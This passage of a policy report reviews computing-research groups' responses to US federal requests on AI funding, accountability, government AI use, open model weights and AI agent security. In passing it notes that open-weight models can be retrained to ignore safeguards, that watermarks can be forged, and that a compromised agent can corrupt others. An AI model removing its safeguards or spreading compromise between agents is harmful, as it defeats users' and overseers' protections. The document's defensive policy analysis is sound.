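By 2026, CRA's contrast between university research and mostly incremental industry research no longer fit the leading AI companies well. These companies use their models to prove conjectures in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for decades. This is basic research, even if it also advertises the models. The companies also have far more computing power than universities. A case for public funding that depends on CRA's description of industry research is therefore out of date.

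Other parts of the reply are more convincing. A company decides which questions its researchers pursue and which methods they publish, and it can end a project when money is short. It also has a conflict of interest when it studies the harm its own products do. Benesch and colleagues named research on AI's effects as an area that industry has little incentive to fund, though as researchers they too had an interest in the answer. Companies still hire many of their researchers from university doctoral programs.

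Universities might also pursue methods that the companies pass over. In July 2025 CCC published a white paper suggesting that the current wave of AI rests on a 15-year-old approach, according to the consortium's *Posts Tagged ‘AI’*. Companies have made rapid progress with that approach, and its age is little indication of how much further it can go. Their success also gives them a reason to keep investing in it, so public money for alternatives is less likely to duplicate their work.

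The objection is therefore a reason to question particular requests, especially those for work that companies now do faster, but not to dismiss the whole case. CCC and CRA made the case hard to assess further, because neither the 2021 response nor the March 2025 one gives a total budget or a way to judge when academic research has enough.

### The 2025 responses

In 2025, CRA took the lead in responding to two requests from the new administration, with CCC assisting. The first, in February, concerned the AI Action Plan and asked for "concrete AI policy actions" (Federal Register, 2025). CCC reported that it drew 8,755 responses, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

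Much of CRA's reply repeated earlier recommendations. Twenty-two people signed it, including Parashar, who had since moved to the University of Utah, and Gropp. They asked the government to sustain a broad range of basic research and to fund NAIRR fully "without delay", along with a Department of Energy program on AI for science and national security. They again called for trustworthy AI that people can understand and for more research training, this time emphasizing undergraduates.

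Their proposal for testing was more ambitious than the closed environment of 2021. AI systems would go through several increasingly complex stages of testing before release, to measure their effects on individuals and the economy and how they fit with specific regulations. But Aiken and colleagues did not say who would run the tests or whether companies would have to take part. They wanted clear national guidelines and an adaptive approach to governance overall, "not mere regulations".

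Energy was a newer concern. They cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of U.S. electricity by 2028. They argued that more power plants would not solve the underlying problem, so they wanted research to make AI more efficient at every step, from preparing data to designing computers.

The language also changed with the administration. The 2021 response answered a question about racial and gender equity and asked for programs to engage underrepresented groups. The 2025 response instead mentioned the needs of rural Americans, cited an order on trustworthy AI from Trump's first term, and said the next AI breakthrough must come from the United States. The main requests for money and equipment stayed much the same.

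The second request, in April, concerned the Strategic Plan. Its suggested subjects included AI for national security and research on AI systems that support American workers (Federal Register, 2025). This time CRA mainly argued that AI cannot thrive without the other sciences. The Computing Community Consortium's summary describes AI as "an amplifier, not a replacement for fundamental scientific inquiry". Scientists in other fields produce the data, ask the questions and check the answers, so CRA wanted sustained funding for all of science and engineering, including the social sciences.

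This argument is harder to dismiss as computer scientists seeking money for themselves, although universities would still receive much of the money. It is strongest for laboratory sciences, where AI systems depend on new measurements, and weaker for mathematics, where they now find and prove major results with much less help from people.

The new Strategic Plan was supposed to guide federal research for three to five years. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) contains 332 responses, and NITRD said it would also consider those submitted for the Action Plan. The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, but the new Strategic Plan seems to have stalled. In late July 2026, the notice about the 2025 comments was still at the top of NITRD's list of posts, and the 2023 version of the plan was apparently still the latest.

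## 2023 and 2024: accountability, government use of AI and open model weights

CCC's earlier submissions were mostly about what research the government should fund. In 2023 agencies also began asking how to check AI systems that companies already sold and officials already used. CCC answered NTIA on AI accountability in June 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on the government's own use of AI that December, and NTIA again on open model weights in March 2024.

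### What NTIA asked about accountability

NTIA published its first request on April 13, 2023, and took comments until June 12. It asked which measures, voluntary or compulsory, would give people outside a company reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA wrote from the comments, explains that accountability also requires companies to face consequences when their systems don't deserve trust.

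NTIA asked 34 questions about evaluations before and after release, certificates, audits, licenses, lessons from regulation in other fields, and the federal government's role. It described a trustworthy system using a list of qualities from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including reliability, security, privacy, fairness, and whether people can understand how the system works.

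### CCC's answer

CCC's response covered methods of accountability, levels of audit, the subjects of accountability, ways to use existing resources and models, and the importance of transparency and the barriers to it. This outline comes from Hunter's summary, which does not give CCC's recommendations or define the levels of audit.

NTIA's own report covers much the same subjects and shows how they are related. Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which developers provide information, evaluators use it to examine the system, and courts, regulators or customers act on the findings.

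Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that predicts which patients will go into septic shock, and advertises that it catches nine cases in ten. The company would document which patients' records it used to build the program, how it tested the program and where the program works badly. Its own staff would evaluate the program before release. An independent auditor could then test the advertised figure on records the company had never seen. The auditor could also check the program against general standards, such as whether it misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. If the program did badly, a regulator could order the company to withdraw it, patients could sue, or hospitals could stop buying it.

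Auditors can't check a claim without access to the records, and an audit that finds problems changes little if nobody can act on it. Goodman similarly argues that disclosure is not enough to make a company accountable.

Responsibility may also be hard to assign. If the company tested the program only on adults and a hospital used it on children, the hospital might be more to blame for a missed case than the company. Goodman focuses on both the developers of AI systems and the organizations that use them.

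### The Chamber of Commerce and the Center for American Progress

Other respondents disagreed about how much of this the government should require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business association, wanted a flexible framework produced by a "transparent, voluntary, risk-based, and multi-stakeholder process". It preferred to rely on existing law first and had strong reservations about compulsory outside audits.

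The Chamber had a practical point, because auditors had few agreed standards for AI. A year later, Goodman acknowledged that developing them would take much more work. Without good standards, a compulsory audit could be expensive for a company and give the public little useful information. But if audits are voluntary, companies with problems to hide have less reason than others to take part.

The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, thought audits had a key role but were not enough on their own. It cited research on the harms of generative AI and on the power of large technology companies. An auditor who examines one product at a time could easily miss problems caused by a few companies controlling much of the market.

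Hunter's summary doesn't show where CCC stood between the Center and the Chamber. But in its advice to OMB six months later, which had some of the same authors, CCC encouraged independent evaluation of every AI system that agencies use. That was closer to the Center's view, at least for government.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA published its report in March 2024. About 1,250 of the comments came from individuals, nearly half of whom objected to companies training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. NTIA largely left copyright to other agencies that were already studying it. Another 175 or so comments came from organizations or from people writing on behalf of institutions. About 15% of these, or roughly 26, came from academic and other research organizations, including CCC.

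Goodman made eight recommendations:

| Type | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Guidelines for AI audits and auditors |
| Guidance | Better standard disclosures, such as "nutrition labels" for AI |
| Guidance | Advice on applying liability law to AI, and adding to it if necessary |
| Support | Money for the people, data and computing power that evaluators need |
| Support | More research on testing AI and tracing where content came from |
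| Requirements | Independent evaluation of high-risk systems, as needed |
| Requirements | A stronger federal capacity to deal with risks common to many sectors |
| Requirements | Sound AI practices by federal suppliers, contractors and grantees |

NTIA's final position on compulsory evaluation was closer to the Center's than to the Chamber's. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) presented audits as the main proposal. But NTIA would have limited the requirement to high-risk systems, and its head, Alan Davidson, said that what counted as high risk would vary by sector, according to Axios (2024). Goodman noted that some agencies could require evaluations under existing law, while others might need new powers.

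The report has much in common with CCC's outline. Goodman discussed transparency at length and looked for models in financial auditing, food and drug regulation, and cybersecurity. But NTIA had already asked about such models in its request, so the similarity is weak evidence of CCC's influence. Goodman does not mention CCC in the executive summary or the introduction, although one note on privacy cites 13 other commenters, including the Chamber. An NTIA employee read every comment, including CCC's.

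Two of the recommendations mattered directly to CRA's members. Goodman wanted Congress to establish and fund NAIRR, partly to give independent evaluators enough computing power. CCC had supported NAIRR since 2021. Goodman also wanted rules for grantees, which mattered to universities because they receive much of their federal research money as grants.

### The government's own use of AI

Unlike NTIA, which could only make recommendations, OMB could instruct agencies. In November 2023 it published a draft memo that would require agencies to manage the risks of any AI they used that affected people's rights or safety. It invited comments on eight questions and received 208 submissions by the December 5 deadline, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). CCC submitted its response on the day of the deadline.

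CCC accepted the aim of responsible AI innovation and concentrated on how agencies could fool themselves. It warned that a system many people had used for a long time without reporting a problem could still fail in rare cases with serious results, and that good data could still lead to bad decisions. It also said that companies had a strong incentive to argue that their products affected neither rights nor safety, since that would reduce scrutiny, and that agencies might fill their public lists of AI uses with projects they expected people to like.

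These are more specific than most of CCC's earlier recommendations, and OMB's final memo of March 28, 2024, dealt with several of them:

| CCC's recommendation | OMB's final memo |
|---|---|
| Encourage independent evaluation of all AI systems | Required for AI that affected rights or safety, though another office in the same agency could do it |
| Reevaluate after software or data changes, and err on the side of doing it too often | Required at least once a year and after significant changes |
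| Monitor systems even when nobody complains | Required for AI that affected rights or safety |
| Explain decisions that a system affects neither rights nor safety | Agencies had to publish a summary and justification when they exempted a system that OMB presumed to have such effects |
| Give people a clear way to seek redress | Human review and a possible remedy for AI that affected rights, where practicable |
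| Put outside experts and ordinary citizens on advisory boards | Agencies could consult outside experts but did not have to |

OMB had already proposed evaluation, monitoring and appeals in its draft, so CCC was largely supporting existing plans. CCC's proposal to extend independent evaluation to all AI went further, but it would have been expensive, especially for small agencies using commercial products that change every few weeks. CCC recognized part of this difficulty and offered no fixed rule for how big an update must be to require a new evaluation.

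According to Griffin, CCC also advised agencies to remember that older or more specialized kinds of AI sometimes work better than generative AI. It suggested that they decide how their separate AI governance bodies will work together.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to meet the new requirements or stop using the affected systems, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with one that encouraged agencies to adopt AI faster but still required them to test and monitor "high-impact" uses and provide a way to appeal.

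### Open model weights

In February 2024, NTIA asked about the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of large AI models. Biden's executive order required a report on the subject. NTIA explained in the request that companies including Meta and Mistral had released models that others could adapt with widely available computers, while the models behind products such as ChatGPT remained closed.

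CCC thought that publishing model weights added little risk. According to Gill (2024), in *CCC Responds to the NTIA's Request for Information*, CCC argued that generative AI is risky mainly because it can quickly produce huge amounts of believable content for almost any purpose. A closed model can do that too, and publishing its weights does not make it more capable. CCC acknowledged a possible exception if someone could recover private training data from the weights. It thought this unlikely, but nobody had proved it impossible.

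CCC was more worried about what would happen if no representative models were open. Outside researchers would be unable to do some work, such as testing models for bias, that companies have little incentive to do themselves. Students might learn about AI mainly from large companies, which could prefer quick, practical training to a broader education. CCC also wanted companies to develop a culture of openness, which it thought could matter as much as regulation and would make later regulation easier.

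The argument about risk leaves out that publishing a model's weights makes it harder to control, even if its abilities stay the same. People can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. CCC based its judgment on the evidence available in early 2024. Models have since become much better at tasks such as finding flaws in software, so that judgment is of little use in assessing the most capable models of 2026.

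The argument about research is stronger, though it doesn't always require publishing the weights. A developer could give selected researchers access under security rules, which fits Goodman's recommendations. But the developer might then choose who studies its model and on what terms. Publishing the weights avoids that problem, and CCC asked only for some models to be open.

NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events (NTIA, 2024). In July 2024 it published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This agreed with CCC's position on what to do in 2024.

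### Detecting AI-generated content

Biden's order also gave NIST several tasks, including work on identifying AI-generated content. In early 2024, Danks, Gill and colleagues told NIST in *The Computing Community Consortium’s Response to the Request for Information* that no tool could detect such content reliably in general. They added that people could remove or forge watermarks, the hidden signals meant to identify it. They recommended creating a national database of AI incidents and training users to spot problems, much as companies train employees to recognize cyberattacks.

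Danks and colleagues also objected to calling an AI system's false answer a "hallucination". They called the term dangerous because it is vague and encourages people to think of AI as human. That year CCC also answered a Department of Energy request about the department's responsibilities under the same order, but CCC's list describes only the request.

### What remained in 2026

Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which removed the basis for much of this work, but some of it continued. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helps companies test their AI systems, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The NIST framework for managing AI risks, on which CCC had commented in 2021 and 2022, remained in use. The new administration went further than NTIA on open weights and encouraged open models in its July 2025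 Action Plan. NTIA's accountability recommendations had never been binding, so the administration did not need to repeal them.

In January 2026, CAISI asked how to secure AI agents, which take actions on their own in real-world systems (NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026)). CRA replied in March with CCC's help. In *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) argued that existing security methods were inadequate for agents. An agent can respond in so many ways that developers can't test them all, and it can act before anyone has time to stop it. When several agents work together, an attacker who takes over one may corrupt the decisions of the others within hours. It is also unclear how people should lend an agent their passwords and other credentials.

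Developers can already record the commands an agent gives and the files it changes, so Greenstadt and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote that there was no way to audit an agent's actions. It is harder to establish why the agent acted as it did and who was responsible, particularly if another AI system wrote its code.

Greenstadt and colleagues' main proposal was for NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop", the idea that people should stay involved in an AI system's decisions, into testable practices. NIST would define who is responsible for AI-written code, when a person must approve it, what records to keep and how to judge whether the supervision is adequate. This is much more precise than CCC's 2016 request for "mechanisms to ensure fairness". But people may struggle to review code properly when agents write it far faster than they can read it. Greenstadt and colleagues also wanted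 research on agents that police other agents, though they said it was too early to know whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI.

Greenstadt and colleagues were less enthusiastic about oversight of universities. One university system was considering "AI Risk Officers" who would have to approve AI research in advance. Greenstadt and colleagues asked who would be qualified to do this and warned that whole fields could stagnate. They argued that academic research affects the public differently from commercial products. Regulating research too early could stifle innovation, they said, while regulating industry too little could leave the public open to exploitation. The distinction is reasonable for most research, but universities stand to benefit from it, and a university experiment with agents that attack computer networks could also do harm if it went wrong.

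The response warns that agents may suffer from "hallucinations", although Taufer and her CCC co-authors had called that term dangerous two years earlier.

That spring, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that these threats discourage people from adopting agents. Most respondents thought the basic principles of cybersecurity still applied but needed adapting. They also suggested that the government publish practical guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards.
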